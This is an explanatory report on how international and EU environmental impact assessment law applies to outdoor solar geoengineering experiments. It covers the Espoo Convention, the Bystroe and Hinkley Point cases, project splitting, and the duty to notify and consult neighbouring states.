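In July 2006, nearly two years after the request, the commission concluded unanimously that significant harm was likely. The dredging would change water levels along the Bystroe branch and destroy floodplain habitat, according to *Finding a common ground for international cooperation*, published by the international commission that protects the Danube (ICPDR). ICPDR's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) reported that a dredger was back at work that November. Ukraine sent a formal notification in April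 2007 and approved the second phase that December without proper consultations.

In May 2008 the parties declared that Ukraine had failed to comply. UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008) includes the Implementation Committee's reasoning, parts of which would be useful in a dispute over a test:

- The states cannot challenge the commission's opinion, although Article 3(7) describes the commission's task as to "advise". If it finds significant harm likely, the state of origin must notify at once.
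- The convention does not clearly require a state to stop work during an inquiry. The committee nevertheless concluded from the convention's preventive purpose that Ukraine should have stopped when Romania asked for one.
- Ukraine had authorised the project in two phases, each with its own environmental procedure. The likelihood of harm applied to both, and the commission thought the second might in some respects be worse.

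This procedure would be less helpful to a neighbouring state that had not been notified of an outdoor test. An inquiry is available only for listed activities, so the neighbour can demand discussions about an unlisted test but cannot require the other state to put the question to experts. A balloon flight would also be over long before a commission could meet. An inquiry would be most useful against a programme with several field seasons, provided that the states had already agreed to treat it as listed. If they had not, they could still agree to ask three experts for an opinion, and a government confident that its test was harmless would have little reason to refuse.

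### How likely is "likely"?

In the Bystroe case, the Implementation Committee wrote that "even a low likelihood" of significant harm should trigger notification. This is a much lower standard than the ordinary meaning of "likely", which is "probable". A state must notify unless it can exclude such harm.

The committee cited UNECE's practical guidance but turned its advice into an obligation. The guidance says only that it "may be advisable" to notify when the likelihood seems low, because other states may otherwise embarrass the government by demanding information after the assessment is over. Some notified states have only wanted to be kept informed.

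The committee then applied the obligation rather leniently. It held that approving the first phase was not a clear breach at the time, because Ukraine had assumed that significant harm was unlikely. If a state must notify unless it can exclude harm, this assumption should not have been enough. The committee was probably reluctant to judge a 2004 decision by a 2006 opinion, since it also held that an inquiry has no retroactive effect.

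The same question arose when Britain approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England about 150 miles from Ireland, without notifying its neighbours. Energy Voice reported that the committee found a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", however unlikely an accident might be. The committee later recommended that Britain hold discussions with possibly affected parties, including those that "cannot exclude" a significant impact (quoted in An Phoblacht, 2016). This recommendation goes a little further than the Bystroe findings because it gives weight to other states' doubts as well as the state of origin's judgement. By March 2017 the committee had also asked Britain to suspend work on the site, according to The Energy Mix's *UN Tells UK to Consult EU Neighbours on Hinkley Site Impacts* (2017).

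Britain denied any breach. In a letter to Germany that July, the UK government (2017) noted that the parties had not endorsed the committee's recommendations at their latest meeting, but it still invited comments on the project's effects abroad. The recommendations were part of a draft decision that also covered other matters, and the parties endorsed none of it. This does not show that they rejected the committee's reading of "likely", but that reading has less authority without their endorsement.

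A different committee took a similar view of Hinkley under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on the public's rights in environmental decisions. The committee held that authorities must consider how bad a nuclear accident would be even if one is very unlikely, as The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* reports.

A nuclear accident is unlikely but could be disastrous. Outdoor tests vary much more in risk. A government can rule out significant harm from releasing a few kilograms of a familiar mineral, and probably from releasing 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide if Reflective's estimates are correct.

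A government could hardly exclude harm from 25,000 tonnes before anyone had modelled the effects on ozone. If the states had agreed to treat the experiment as listed, the committee's standard would therefore require notification at that early stage. This would be so even if a full assessment later found no significant risk, in which case customary law would not require notification.

Any party planning a large test would be sensible to apply the stricter standard. The committee stressed that acknowledging a possible impact does not prevent a project from going ahead after the procedure, so a government loses little by notifying others when it may not have had to.

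### The procedure when the convention applies

If a test reaches this stage, Articles 3 to 7 require the following steps:

1. The state of origin notifies every party it thinks the test may affect, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. It describes the test, any known impact abroad and the kind of decision it will take, and it sets a reasonable deadline for a reply.
2. The notified state replies and says whether it wants to take part. If it declines or does not answer in time, the state of origin owes it none of the later steps.
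3. The state of origin sends the assessment documents to the affected state. Appendix II lists their minimum contents, whereas custom leaves the contents largely to each state.
4. The two states make sure that people in the affected area can see the documents and comment on them. Those people must have an opportunity equivalent to the one given to the public in the state of origin.
5. The states consult about the impact and how to reduce it. They can discuss alternatives, including not carrying out the test at all.
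6. The state of origin takes due account of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, and sends the affected state its decision with reasons. If important new information appears before the test begins, either state can ask for talks about revising the decision.
7. If either state asks, they decide together whether to study the effects afterwards. If such a study finds significant harm, they must consult on how to reduce it.

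UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention* (2009) suggests that a country that normally allows three weeks for consultation may need six or seven when another state is involved. The public usually has 30 to 40 days to comment on the plan for the assessment and 40 to 60 days to comment on the finished report, a total of ten to fourteen weeks. Translating documents and writing the assessment take additional time. A research team that depends on a particular season's winds would have to start the process the year before.

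The order of the steps also matters. Ukraine sent Romania the assessment for the first phase almost four months after approving the work. For the second phase, Ukraine gave two weeks' notice of an event that it treated as a consultation between governments but that Romania thought was a public meeting.

A government also has to know which of its decisions is the final one. The Implementation Committee held that states may choose which decision counts as final, but only among those that set the environmental conditions. If an environment ministry approves the type and quantity of particles and an aviation authority then clears the launch, the procedure must come before the ministry's approval. By the time the aviation authority acts, a neighbouring state can no longer influence those conditions.

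Article 2(8) preserves national laws that protect information whose release would harm industrial secrecy or national security. A company planning a commercial test might use such a law to withhold the composition of a new particle, and the affected state could then hardly judge the particle's toxicity for itself. In June 2026 the EU argued that Article 2(8) covers Poland's border defences in the Białowieża Forest themselves, not just information about them. The article's wording does not support this, since it mentions only the supply of information. But a government that regarded solar geoengineering as a security matter might well try the same argument.

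### Whether the Kyiv Protocol reaches a research programme

Assessing tests one at a time does little to address concerns about where a series of tests will lead. Article 2(7) of the Espoo Convention requires assessment only of individual projects, and the parties need only "endeavour" to apply the same principles to policies, plans and programmes.

In 2003 the parties to the Espoo Convention adopted a separate protocol in Kyiv on strategic environmental assessment, the assessment of a plan or programme before it determines what individual projects will look like. If applied to solar geoengineering, the protocol would let a government and its neighbours examine all five stages of the hypothetical sulphur programme together before any sulphur is released, which would be a good way to address project splitting.

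But a publicly funded research programme would probably fall outside the protocol's compulsory rules. These cover plans and programmes that legal or administrative provisions require and that an authority prepares or adopts. The plan must also belong to a listed sector, such as energy, industry or transport, and set the framework for later permits for listed projects. A funding agency's call for experiments usually meets none of these conditions, and outdoor tests are not listed projects. The protocol also exempts financial and budget plans, and a government could try to describe a research fund as one.

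The result might be different if a government adopted an official programme that fixed the sites, quantities and conditions for later test permits. The protocol lets a party choose to assess other programmes that set the framework for permits. If the government chose to assess its programme, and significant effects abroad were likely, it would have to notify the affected parties before adopting the programme. A neighbour that expected such effects could also ask to be notified.

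Britain has signed but not ratified the protocol, so ARIA's programme is outside it in any case. Sweden and the EU are parties, and a 2001 EU directive imposes similar duties on member states.

### What the EU's EIA Directive adds

The EU has its own directive on environmental impact assessment, which binds Sweden but no longer binds Britain. If a project in one member state is likely to affect another significantly, the directive gives the affected state a right to information and consultation. When the EU joined Espoo in 1997, it acknowledged that the directive then in force did not cover relations with parties outside the EU. The agreement on the European Economic Area extends the current directive to Norway. Britain is outside both the EU and that area, so it would have to rely on Espoo to be informed and consulted about a Swedish project.

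The directive's lists are longer than Appendix I. Some projects always need an EIA, while for others the member state decides case by case or by setting thresholds. One entry covers projects of no more than two years that are mainly for developing and testing new methods. But this entry applies only to types of project that the directive lists elsewhere, so it would cover a trial chemical plant but not a release of particles.

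The directive also defines a project as construction work, an installation or another intervention in the natural surroundings. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that renewing an airport's operating permit was not a project if it involved no physical change to the site. A research team could use that judgment to argue that flights from an existing airport are not a project either. An opponent could reply that releasing particles is an intervention in nature, but would still have to show that the release is covered by one of the directive's lists.

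The EU could change this by adding outdoor tests to the directive, as it did in 2009 with underground storage sites for captured carbon dioxide. Member states may also adopt stricter rules. Without such a rule, the directive would not require an assessment of a small balloon test in Sweden, and an official who received an application for one would have to look for a duty in other Swedish law and in custom.

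## Writing the impact assessment

Customary international law leaves the contents of an environmental impact assessment (EIA) to each state, so an official writing one for an outdoor test must look elsewhere for a list of what to include. The International Law Commission sets one minimum requirement, which is that the EIA evaluate possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states, because those states need that information to judge the risk to themselves. Appendix II of the Espoo Convention lists nine items, including alternatives, gaps in knowledge and a summary for lay readers. *Code of Conduct for Responsible Geoengineering Research* (Hubert, 2017), which is voluntary, has a much longer list for outdoor experiments. A government outside Espoo need not follow either list, but if it did, other states would find it hard to argue that the assessment had left something out.

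### What to put in the document

The assessor should first describe the material to be released, its particle size and mass, and the height, place and dates of the release. The mass should be given for each flight and for the whole programme. The description should also include what the material turns into (sulphur dioxide, for example, gradually becomes droplets of sulphuric acid) and anything else that comes down, such as the balloon. Reviewers must see the composition of a new particle even if the company otherwise keeps it secret.

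The assessor then has to predict where the material will go. Weather forecasts are reliable for only a few days, so a team planning months ahead should run its model with the winds of the same weeks in many past years. This produces a map of the countries the plume might cross, with an estimate of how much material could land on each square metre. The government will need the same map to decide whom to notify. Hubert also asks for a baseline, meaning the conditions before the release and how much they vary naturally. Without one, nobody can tell afterwards whether the test changed anything.

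For the worst case, the assessor should assume that the plan fails. If a balloon carrying 2 kg of chalk bursts and its whole load lands on one football pitch, each square metre receives less than a third of a gram, and no further analysis is needed. Reflective wants to release 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a poisonous gas. The worst case for that release is probably a tank bursting on the runway at take-off, which could endanger people near the airport. This would concern another state only if the airport were close to a border.

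Espoo requires the assessor to describe reasonable alternatives, including not carrying out the activity. Hubert asks for a scientific reason why a less invasive method would not do. Researchers can often use a laboratory chamber, a volcanic plume or the bright tracks that ships leave in clouds instead. One ARIA-funded project studies how milligrams of mineral dust age in the stratosphere and returns all the dust to the ground. A team that wants to release kilograms for the same purpose should explain what it would learn that it could not learn from milligrams. In assessing the option of no test, the assessor should count the knowledge that would be lost but not the damage from unchecked warming, because the test would not reduce that damage.

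The assessor should give ranges instead of single figures, state the methods and assumptions behind them, and list the unknowns. Hubert's code warns against treating a lack of knowledge as an absence of risk. If nobody has measured how a new particle reacts with ozone, the assessor can calculate the ozone loss for the fastest plausible reaction and see whether it matters.

The team should take measurements to check the assessor's predictions, such as how quickly the plume will spread and how much of it will fall out. Reflective expects to follow its plume for only a few weeks, but sulphur stays in the stratosphere far longer. The assessor should state that after the tracking ends, the team will have only its model to estimate what happens to the sulphur.

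The team should also set stopping rules before the test, with measurable limits and a named person with the authority to stop it. A ship's crew can turn off the sprayers if the wind shifts towards a reef. But nobody can recall particles from the stratosphere, so most of the rules for a balloon flight, such as limits on wind direction, have to apply before the release. In a series of flights, the team should cancel the next flight if measurements from the previous one fall outside the predicted range.

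### Who reviews it

The operator normally carries out the assessment. The International Law Commission presumes that the state will name an authority to evaluate the assessment and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. Hubert asks for an independent review before anyone decides whether the test goes ahead. Where the law requires no permit, she prefers an independent body to oversee the assessment. If there is no such body, the team should publish the assessment well before the test so that outsiders can examine it.

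ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* describes one of the more developed procedures. A team must obtain an independent environmental and legal assessment and share it with the local community. A committee of outside experts then examines the whole plan and makes a recommendation. ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision, publishes the committee's letter and explains any disagreement with it. Committee members may criticise the decision publicly. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance*, a paper updated in August 2025, they receive a fixed rate regardless of their advice, and they declare conflicts of interest.

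This is far better than letting a team review itself, but the funder still pays the committee and can overrule it. The committee's criteria, listed in the August 2025 paper, include risks to the experimenters, the local environment and property, but not risks to other countries. Although ARIA refuses to fund anything that international law prohibits, a government that relied on this procedure to meet its duty of prevention should add a question about harm abroad and have officials outside the funding agency check the answer.

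### Craik's three problems

An assessor could cover every item on these lists and still not address what most objectors worry about. Craik (2015), in *International EIA Law and Geoengineering*, set out three problems with applying the existing rules to geoengineering:

- **The trigger.** Nearly all EIA laws apply only when a significant environmental impact is likely. Craik thought this might not be cautious enough, given how people currently feel about the risks of geoengineering.
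- **The scope.** Assessors have traditionally studied direct physical impacts. Many concerns about geoengineering research are about the environmental and social risks of the technology it may lead to.
- **Consultation.** EIA laws provide for consulting affected states and affected members of the public. Many geoengineering activities would affect the global commons, such as the high seas, and no institution clearly has the job of receiving a notification on their behalf. The wider worries about the technology have no geographical limit either, so it is uncertain whom to consult.

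*Designing Procedural Mechanisms for the Governance of Solar Radiation Management Field Experiments* (Blackstock, Craik and colleagues, 2015) reports several possible remedies for these problems from a workshop of 17 officials, scientists and governance scholars in Ottawa. The participants did not try to agree on the remedies. Some of the scientists were interested in running such experiments, and the invited civil society groups could not attend, so the discussion probably leaned towards letting small tests proceed.

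One group raised the idea of requiring an EIA for small tests that researchers could easily scale up. The workshop considered a proposal to spray a few tens of kilograms of water from a tethered balloon one kilometre up. Under this rule, that test might need an EIA because the same equipment could later deliver particles, even though the assessor would find no physical harm to report.

Hubert's code applies to every outdoor geoengineering experiment, whatever its size, so it has no threshold of harm. But whether the code applies then depends on the researchers' purpose. If two ships sprayed identical plumes of salt, only a crew that disclosed an interest in geoengineering would have to assess the effects. Hubert acknowledges that an independent authority may struggle to classify research with more than one purpose, and she relies on researchers to be open about their intentions.

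The parties to the treaties on dumping at sea found a simpler solution for ocean fertilisation, in which researchers add nutrients to the sea so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Armeni and Redgwell (2015), in *International legal and regulatory issues of climate geoengineering governance*, explain that the 2010 assessment framework has no exemption for small experiments, but requires less information about some projects than others. This seems the best model for solar geoengineering too. A team releasing 2 kg of chalk could write its assessment in a day or two, and the government could require one without claiming that the release was dangerous.

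On scope, participants suggested a strategic environmental assessment of the whole research programme, which could cover social and ethical questions that most of them thought unsuitable for an EIA. They also suggested a review board to judge whether a test had enough scientific merit. A strategic assessment suits Craik's second problem well, but it needs a programme to assess. A privately funded start-up may never publish a research programme, and the Kyiv Protocol would probably not require a government to assess its own.

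The workshop discussed public registers of planned tests as a means of consultation. Craik and Moore (2014), in *Disclosure-based Governance for Climate Engineering Research*, had already argued that disclosure could reduce environmental and social concerns and make the research more legitimate. A register partly solves the third problem, because the government does not need to work out in advance who might care, but it does not oblige anyone to respond to the people who read it. Only one of the workshop's three groups wanted registration to be compulsory, partly because others thought such a rule would be too hard to enforce.

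### Two kilograms, or a path to deployment

Suppose a team wants to release 2 kg of particles to measure how they clump together. Some argue that the assessor should judge only the effects of releasing that amount. Others see the test as a step towards cooling the planet and argue that the assessor should judge it as one.

The narrow view is much easier to apply. An assessment of deployment would be mostly guesswork, because the assessor wouldn't know the material, the quantity, the place or the government in charge. Deployment would also need its own EIA. And if the assessor counts the chance that the test leads to deployment, it seems only fair to count the chance that it reveals a flaw and leads people to abandon the idea. In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, Davies and Vinders point out a related oddity in the European debate, where opponents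 cite precaution as a reason against research, although more research is usually a precautionary response.

Supporters of the wider view reply that an EIA at the point of deployment comes too late. By then companies may own the patents, engineers will have built the aircraft, and many people's jobs will depend on the programme. Participants in the Ottawa workshop raised this worry about technological lock-in, and were also concerned that the public might see government approval of a test as a sign of weaker commitment to cutting emissions. That harm, if real, starts with the first test, whether or not deployment follows.

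Some lawyers see no clear line between research and deployment. Armeni and Redgwell cite a study for Germany's environment agency, led by Ralph Bodle and Sebastian Oberthür, which proposed one set of rules for both. The rules would generally prohibit geoengineering, but a government could exempt a small experiment after an EIA and independent expert advice. The 2 kg release could therefore go ahead even under this version of the wider view.

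Supporters of the wider view can quote the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion. Paragraph 298 says that states may have to assess the specific climate effects of individual projects, for example to cover "their possible downstream effects". Drilling for oil, for instance, releases some greenhouse gas, but customers release far more when they burn the oil. An opponent of the 2 kg test could argue that if an assessor must count what other people later do with the oil, the assessor must also count what other people later do with the test's results.

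The comparison is weak. The Court was discussing greenhouse gas emissions, and it did not define "downstream". Companies extract oil so that people will burn it, and burning it requires no new government decision. Many decisions would have to be made between a 2 kg test and deployment, and the test results might be a reason not to continue. The oil field's downstream effects are also physical, whereas much of the concern about a test is political. The passage does show that an assessment must sometimes cover effects beyond the site and beyond the operator's own actions, but it does not require the EIA to cover a hypothetical deployment.

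Opponents would do better to rely on the duty to consider the cumulative effects of planned activities. If the team has money and a timetable for releasing 2 kg this year and 2 tonnes next year, the EIA should cover both releases. It should leave out the possibility that somebody might one day use the findings to design a deployment, which the government should address in a programme assessment or a public debate. The team should also state its purpose and intended next step in a paragraph, so that readers can later check whether it kept to the plan.

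This leaves the opponents' political objection largely unaddressed, and a longer EIA would not address it either. The Ottawa participants feared that, without an agreed research programme, any single experiment could become a referendum on the whole field.

### Many small releases

Project splitting means dividing a programme into parts so small that none triggers an assessment alone. A company that releases 900 kg of sulphur dioxide on each flight would stay below the National Academies' limit of 1,000 kg for one experiment if it counted each flight as a separate experiment. At 0.2 microwatts per square metre for each tonne, a flight would produce a forcing of 0.18 microwatts per square metre, also well below Parson and Keith's lower line.

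| Year | Flights | Sulphur dioxide released | Forcing from one flight (microwatts per square metre) | Forcing from the year's flights (microwatts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 tonnes | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 200 | 180 tonnes | 0.18 | 36 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 3,600 tonnes | 0.18 | 720 |

An official who assesses each flight separately will find the same harmless release 4,210 times. But in the third year, the company alone releases 360 times the Academies' yearly limit for the whole world. That amount does not prove that the programme is dangerous, since the Ruang eruption released about 80 times as much. However, the official can no longer rely on a two-page check and needs someone to model the fallout and the effects on ozone.

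The company may not intend to evade the rules, since researchers have good reasons to start small, but the effect on the assessment is the same whatever its intent.

A government can prevent splitting by assessing the whole programme before the first flight. It would then know about the 3,600 tonnes while it could still easily refuse them. ARIA's procedure similarly lets a team seek approval for a series of linked experiments together. But a plan for the third year will be vague in the first, and a company that expects trouble can leave it out.

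The official can add up the releases without relying on the company to be honest about its plans. The official keeps a running total for each material and orders a fuller assessment when the total passes a set amount. The total has to include other operators' releases, or four companies could divide the flights between them and each stay below that amount. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2025 that the combined acts of several states and private actors can create a risk of significant harm, even when nobody can tell how much each contributed. A government can count only the flights it knows about, so it needs a compulsory domestic register and some exchange of figures with other governments.

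The period over which releases are totalled also matters. A yearly total makes some sense for stratospheric sulphur, although part of one year's release is still aloft in the next. For sea salt, which stays in the air only briefly, a total for each stretch of coast and each season would be more useful.

The government can also require a new assessment before each expansion, as Nicaragua promised to do for its dredging. The International Law Commission would require new permission for a major change to an activity that already carries a risk, and its examples include a change in the volume or type of production. Hubert's code calls for reassessment whenever a change could plausibly cause harm that nobody had considered.

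This method fails if each assessor compares the new stage only with the last one. A programme that starts at 1 tonne a year and doubles ten times reaches 1,024 tonnes a year, yet no assessor has examined more than a doubling. Each new assessment should therefore cover the total since the programme began.

These methods work best together, and a permit can combine them fairly simply. It could allow the company 9 tonnes in the first year and expire when the company reaches that amount or the year ends. To continue, the company would have to submit its measurements, its total so far and its plan for the following years.

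### How to recognise a poor assessment

A reader who suspects that an assessment is poor can first check its date. If the team finished it after the first release, the government cannot have used it to decide whether to allow that release. Costa Rica's late road studies failed for a similar reason. An assessment dated a week before launch is also somewhat suspect if the team had already hired the aircraft and announced the flight.

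A missing worst case is also easy to spot. A weak assessor describes the test only as planned, then compares it with something large, such as aviation or a volcano. The comparison may be accurate, but it doesn't show what would happen if the tank leaked or the particles clumped and came down in one valley. Such an assessor often also gives a figure for one flight but no total for all flights.

The reader should then find out who reviewed the document. If only the funder did, the reviewers already wanted the results and may have been reluctant to find a reason to stop the experiment. Hubert's code would have the assessment include the sources of funding, any conflicts of interest and the names of the people who prepared it. It also helps to know who chose the reviewers and what changes the reviewers asked for. A plan that passed review unchanged may simply have been good, but a careful official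 would ask to see the comments.

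## Notifying and consulting other states

If an assessment confirms a risk of significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify and consult the countries at risk before it decides whether to allow the test. The International Court of Justice has added little detail to these duties. Most of the practical rules come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which are only proposals where they go beyond customary law. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) recalls that the Commission recommended a convention based on the articles. Without one, a government that misses a deadline in the articles does not necessarily break the law.

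| Question | Proposed in the 2001 articles | Required by custom |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to notify | Every state likely to be affected | The same, where consultation is necessary to work out precautions |
| When | Once the assessment shows a risk, and before any decision to permit the test | Early enough for talks to influence the precautions |
| What to send | The assessment and the technical information behind it | Nothing specific, but enough for genuine talks |
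| How long to wait | Up to six months for a reply | No fixed period |
| If the states disagree | The test may go ahead, but the state of origin must take the other state's interests into account | Talks in good faith, with no veto |
| If a state was not notified | It can ask for reasons and then for consultations | No settled procedure |
| The public | Inform the people at risk, at home and abroad, and ask for their views | Disputed |

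### Whom to notify, and when

The government can use the plume map from the assessment to identify the countries where harm could be significant. If the government learns after the release that it missed a country, the International Law Commission expects it to notify that country as soon as it has had a reasonable time to confirm that harm there could be significant.

The notice normally goes through diplomatic channels, or through a third country if the two states have no diplomatic relations. The government must send it even if a company is running the test.

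The Commission traces the duty to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity". The case strongly supports a duty to warn others of a known and deadly danger, but it gives much weaker support for a duty to notify them of a test that might slightly thin the ozone layer.

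### What to send

Article 8 requires the state of origin to send the other state its raw data and the analysis that led it to conclude there was a risk. It must also pass on relevant data that arrive later, but it does not have to do new research for the other state. For a season of sea-salt spraying near a foreign reef, the state of origin might send its estimates of salt deposits, the baseline measurements, the worst case and the rules for stopping.

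Under Article 14, a government may withhold information vital to national security, industrial secrets and information concerning intellectual property, but it must still co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. If a company wants to keep secret how it makes a new particle, the government could perhaps withhold the manufacturing process but send the toxicity tests and the results on ozone, which the other state would need for the consultation.

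Article 13 extends the duty to the people at risk. Governments should inform them and ask for their views, because the Commission thought that informing people without consulting them would defeat the purpose. People abroad can receive the information through their own government if direct contact is impractical. The notified government should also inform its own public before it replies. A notice in one language with a three-week deadline would leave little time for this.

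### How long to wait

Article 8 gives the other state at most six months to reply. If it replies after three weeks, the state of origin can move on to consultations or to its decision. If no reply comes, the state of origin can decide once the six months are over, but silence does not count as consent and the duty to prevent harm continues. A careful official would ask for an acknowledgement, send a reminder and keep a record of both.

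A six-month wait can make a research team miss a whole field season. Customary international law sets no period for consultation, so a government could reasonably allow less time for a simple test. Two months might be enough for a sea-salt experiment that affects one neighbouring state. Two months would be hard to defend for a release of 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, because the notified states would need to run their own models.

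### If a state objects

Either side can ask for consultations under Article 9, and they should agree at the start how long the talks will last. The standard of good faith comes partly from the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, in which Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from a lake that fed a shared river. The tribunal held that consultations must be genuine and not "mere formalities". The International Court of Justice later added that negotiations are not meaningful if one side insists on its own position without considering any change.

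The duty to consult in good faith also applies to states that object to a test. A government that opposes all solar geoengineering may find this difficult, since the only change it wants is cancellation. It can propose cancellation, but it should also be willing to discuss ways to make the test safer, such as wind limits and monitoring.

The Commission refused to give the affected state a veto because that state might use it in bad faith to block the talks. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the other state's interests into account, and that state keeps whatever legal rights it had. The state of origin should publish its reasons, including why it rejected particular requests, because it will otherwise have trouble showing that it considered them.

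Article 10 lists factors that the two states should weigh, without ranking them. Suppose the assessment of the sea-salt experiment finds a risk to the neighbour's coral:

- **Risk and prevention.** The states ask how likely the damage is, and whether the crew could prevent it by switching off the sprayers when the wind changes. They also consider whether anyone could restore the reef afterwards.
- **Importance.** They compare the test's advantages for the state of origin with the possible harm to the neighbour.
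- **Cost.** The operator or the state of origin normally pays for precautions. If the neighbour wants more protection than the law requires, it may have to contribute.
- **Alternatives.** They consider whether the team could work elsewhere or by other means. If the ship could learn as much 300 km away, this factor alone might settle the matter.
- **Standards.** They look at what the neighbour allows at home. A country that lets desalination plants discharge brine beside the same reef can hardly insist on no added salt at all.

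The importance of a test is the hardest of these factors to judge. Article 10 mentions advantages for the state of origin, but an experiment mainly produces knowledge, which other countries could also use if the team publishes it. The list of factors is open-ended, so the states can count this wider benefit. But an opponent may see the same knowledge as a step towards a technology it fears, and Article 10 gives no method for weighing a benefit that one side considers a harm.

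### When a state hears of a test from the newspapers

A state that received no notice can request it under Article 11. It must document reasonable grounds for believing that the test may cause it significant harm. The International Law Commission wanted more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", because the request could lead to a suspension. The state of origin then reviews its assessment. If it still finds no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons within a reasonable time. If those reasons do not satisfy the other state, the two must promptly begin consultations. While they consult, the state of origin must, if asked, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the test for a reasonable period.

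A government with a model showing ozone loss over its territory could meet these conditions, but distrust of geoengineering alone would not be enough. A state that has received no data may struggle to document a risk, and a balloon flight may be over before the state has written its request. Article 11 is much more useful against a programme that will run for several seasons.

Customary international law does not clearly include this procedure. But a government that ignored a well-documented request would have difficulty showing due diligence, because the Court held in 2025 that states must not disregard plausible indications of risk.

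### The case for earlier notice

The Court's 2015 ruling puts notification after the assessment, so other states may never hear of a test that screening has cleared. They have the least say in deciding whether a test poses any risk, which is the decision that matters most to them.

Some international lawyers think the Court reached this position because it based the duty to assess only on the duty to prevent harm. States also have a duty to co-operate, which is equally well established in environmental law. If an assessment is meant only to prevent harm, one government's experts can complete it alone as a technical exercise, and the government notifies other states at the end. If the assessment is also a form of co-operation, the government must take other states' concerns seriously while it is still forming its view, so notice and consultation become central to the assessment. On this view,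 an assessment also gives states an orderly way to argue about a project when they disagree about its risks.

*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2025) supports part of the argument for earlier notice. The Court placed the duty to co-operate beside the duty of prevention and held that it applies to all states. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which is not binding, also calls for consultation "at an early stage" about activities that *may* have a significant adverse effect across borders. But the Court kept its two conditions for notification when it could have dropped them. Earlier notice is a reasonable reading of what co-operation ought to mean, but no court has required it as a general rule.

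Consulting a neighbouring state early also has practical benefits. The neighbour may know things that the assessor does not, such as where its fish spawn or which lakes are already acidic, and it can point out a mistake before anyone has hired the aircraft. A government will also be more reluctant to change its conclusion after publishing it.

Critics of earlier notice can point out that a government has little to send before it has assessed the test. A notice that gives only a date, a place and a payload may alarm readers more than it informs them, and they may take it as an admission of danger. If governments had to announce every harmless release, notices about dangerous ones might be overlooked. Opponents of the research would also get an early chance to delay a test that poses no physical risk.

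Most of these objections concern formal notification and consultation, and are much weaker against simply telling people about an experiment. A government could publish its finding of no risk, with its reasons, a month or two before the release. It would not have to open talks unless another state produced evidence under a procedure like the one in Article 11. This would solve most of the problem and take only a few pages. For a large programme, however, a government should ask the countries under the likely plume what the assessment ought to cover before anyone starts writing it.

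### One opposite bank, or 190 countries

The Court developed these rules in disputes about rivers, where it was obvious whom to notify. A stratospheric release large enough to affect the climate could concern every country. Sadat, in *Challenges in Governing Solar Radiation Management (SRM) through Principle of No-Harm*, argues that stratospheric injection will have cross-border consequences "by its very nature", but a release of a few kilograms of particles could have such consequences without causing harm.

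The 2001 articles are poorly suited to activities that affect many states. The Commission expected an activity to involve a few states, each of which could ask for consultations. If a government spent one working day talking to each of 190 countries, it would need 38 weeks, so in practice it would have to invite them all to the same meeting. The Commission suggested that, where many countries are affected, states could use "competent international organizations" to exchange information during an activity. Using them for the first notice as well would be sensible.

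On the high seas, there may be nobody to notify. The Institut de Droit International (2023) notes that the articles cover only foreign ships and platforms there. The government responsible for a cloud brightening ship might therefore have to notify the flag states of a fishing fleet, but not have to notify anyone about possible harm to the fish.

A government planning an outdoor test can notify its neighbours, notify all states through a UN body, or put the test on a public register. States have tried versions of all three for weather modification or for spraying near a border. Under each arrangement, at least some notices did not depend on proof of a risk of significant harm.

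### Notice to neighbours

Canada and the United States agreed in March 1975 to tell each other about weather modification. The Government of Canada's *Agreement Between Canada and the United States of America* (1975) covers any such activity within 200 miles (about 320 km) of their border, whether or not it could harm anyone. It also covers activities farther away if either government judges that they may significantly affect the atmosphere over the other's territory.

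The agreement defines weather modification as activities intended to change the "composition, behaviour, or dynamics of the atmosphere". A stratospheric release deliberately changes the composition of the air, if only locally, so a balloon test near the border would probably qualify. This is so even if the research team only wants to take measurements, because it has to add the particles to take them.

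Each government must notify the other before it begins its own activity, as far in advance as possible. When a private operator reports its plans, the responsible agency passes the information to the other government, if possible before the activity starts. The two governments expected this transfer to take no more than five working days. Either government can ask for consultations, by telephone if the matter is urgent. In an extreme emergency, such as a forest fire, a government may act first and notify the other afterwards.

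An official can apply the 200-mile rule with a map, without predicting any harm. The rule also makes sending a notice much less embarrassing, because a notice implies nothing about danger. But distance from a border means little for particles that stay in the stratosphere for a year. Under Article VII, the agreement also does not imply "any generally applicable rule of international law", so nobody can cite it as proof that customary law requires such notice.

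Colombia and Ecuador reached their agreement only after years of argument. From 2000 Colombia sprayed coca plantations from the air with a herbicide containing glyphosate. According to *Wait a Second-Is That Rain or Herbicide?* (2011), Ecuador complained that the spray was crossing the border, making people ill and killing food crops, and that Colombia had refused to co-operate for eight years. Ecuador accepted that the wind had caused some of the drift, but accused Colombian pilots of spraying on the border itself.

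In January 2007 Ecuador's president announced that Colombia would notify his country of spraying operations (UPI, *Ecuador and Colombia end drug row*, 2007). Ecuador still took the case to the International Court of Justice in March 2008. The promise of notice had not settled whether the spraying was safe or how close to the border it should come.

The two countries settled in September 2013, before the Court ruled. Under the terms summarised in the order closing the case (International Court of Justice, 2013), Colombia would not spray within an exclusion zone along the border, and a joint commission would check whether herbicide sprayed outside the zone was drifting into Ecuador. The zone would gradually shrink as long as no herbicide was drifting across. The agreement also set operating rules for the spraying and provided for continuing information exchange and dispute settlement.

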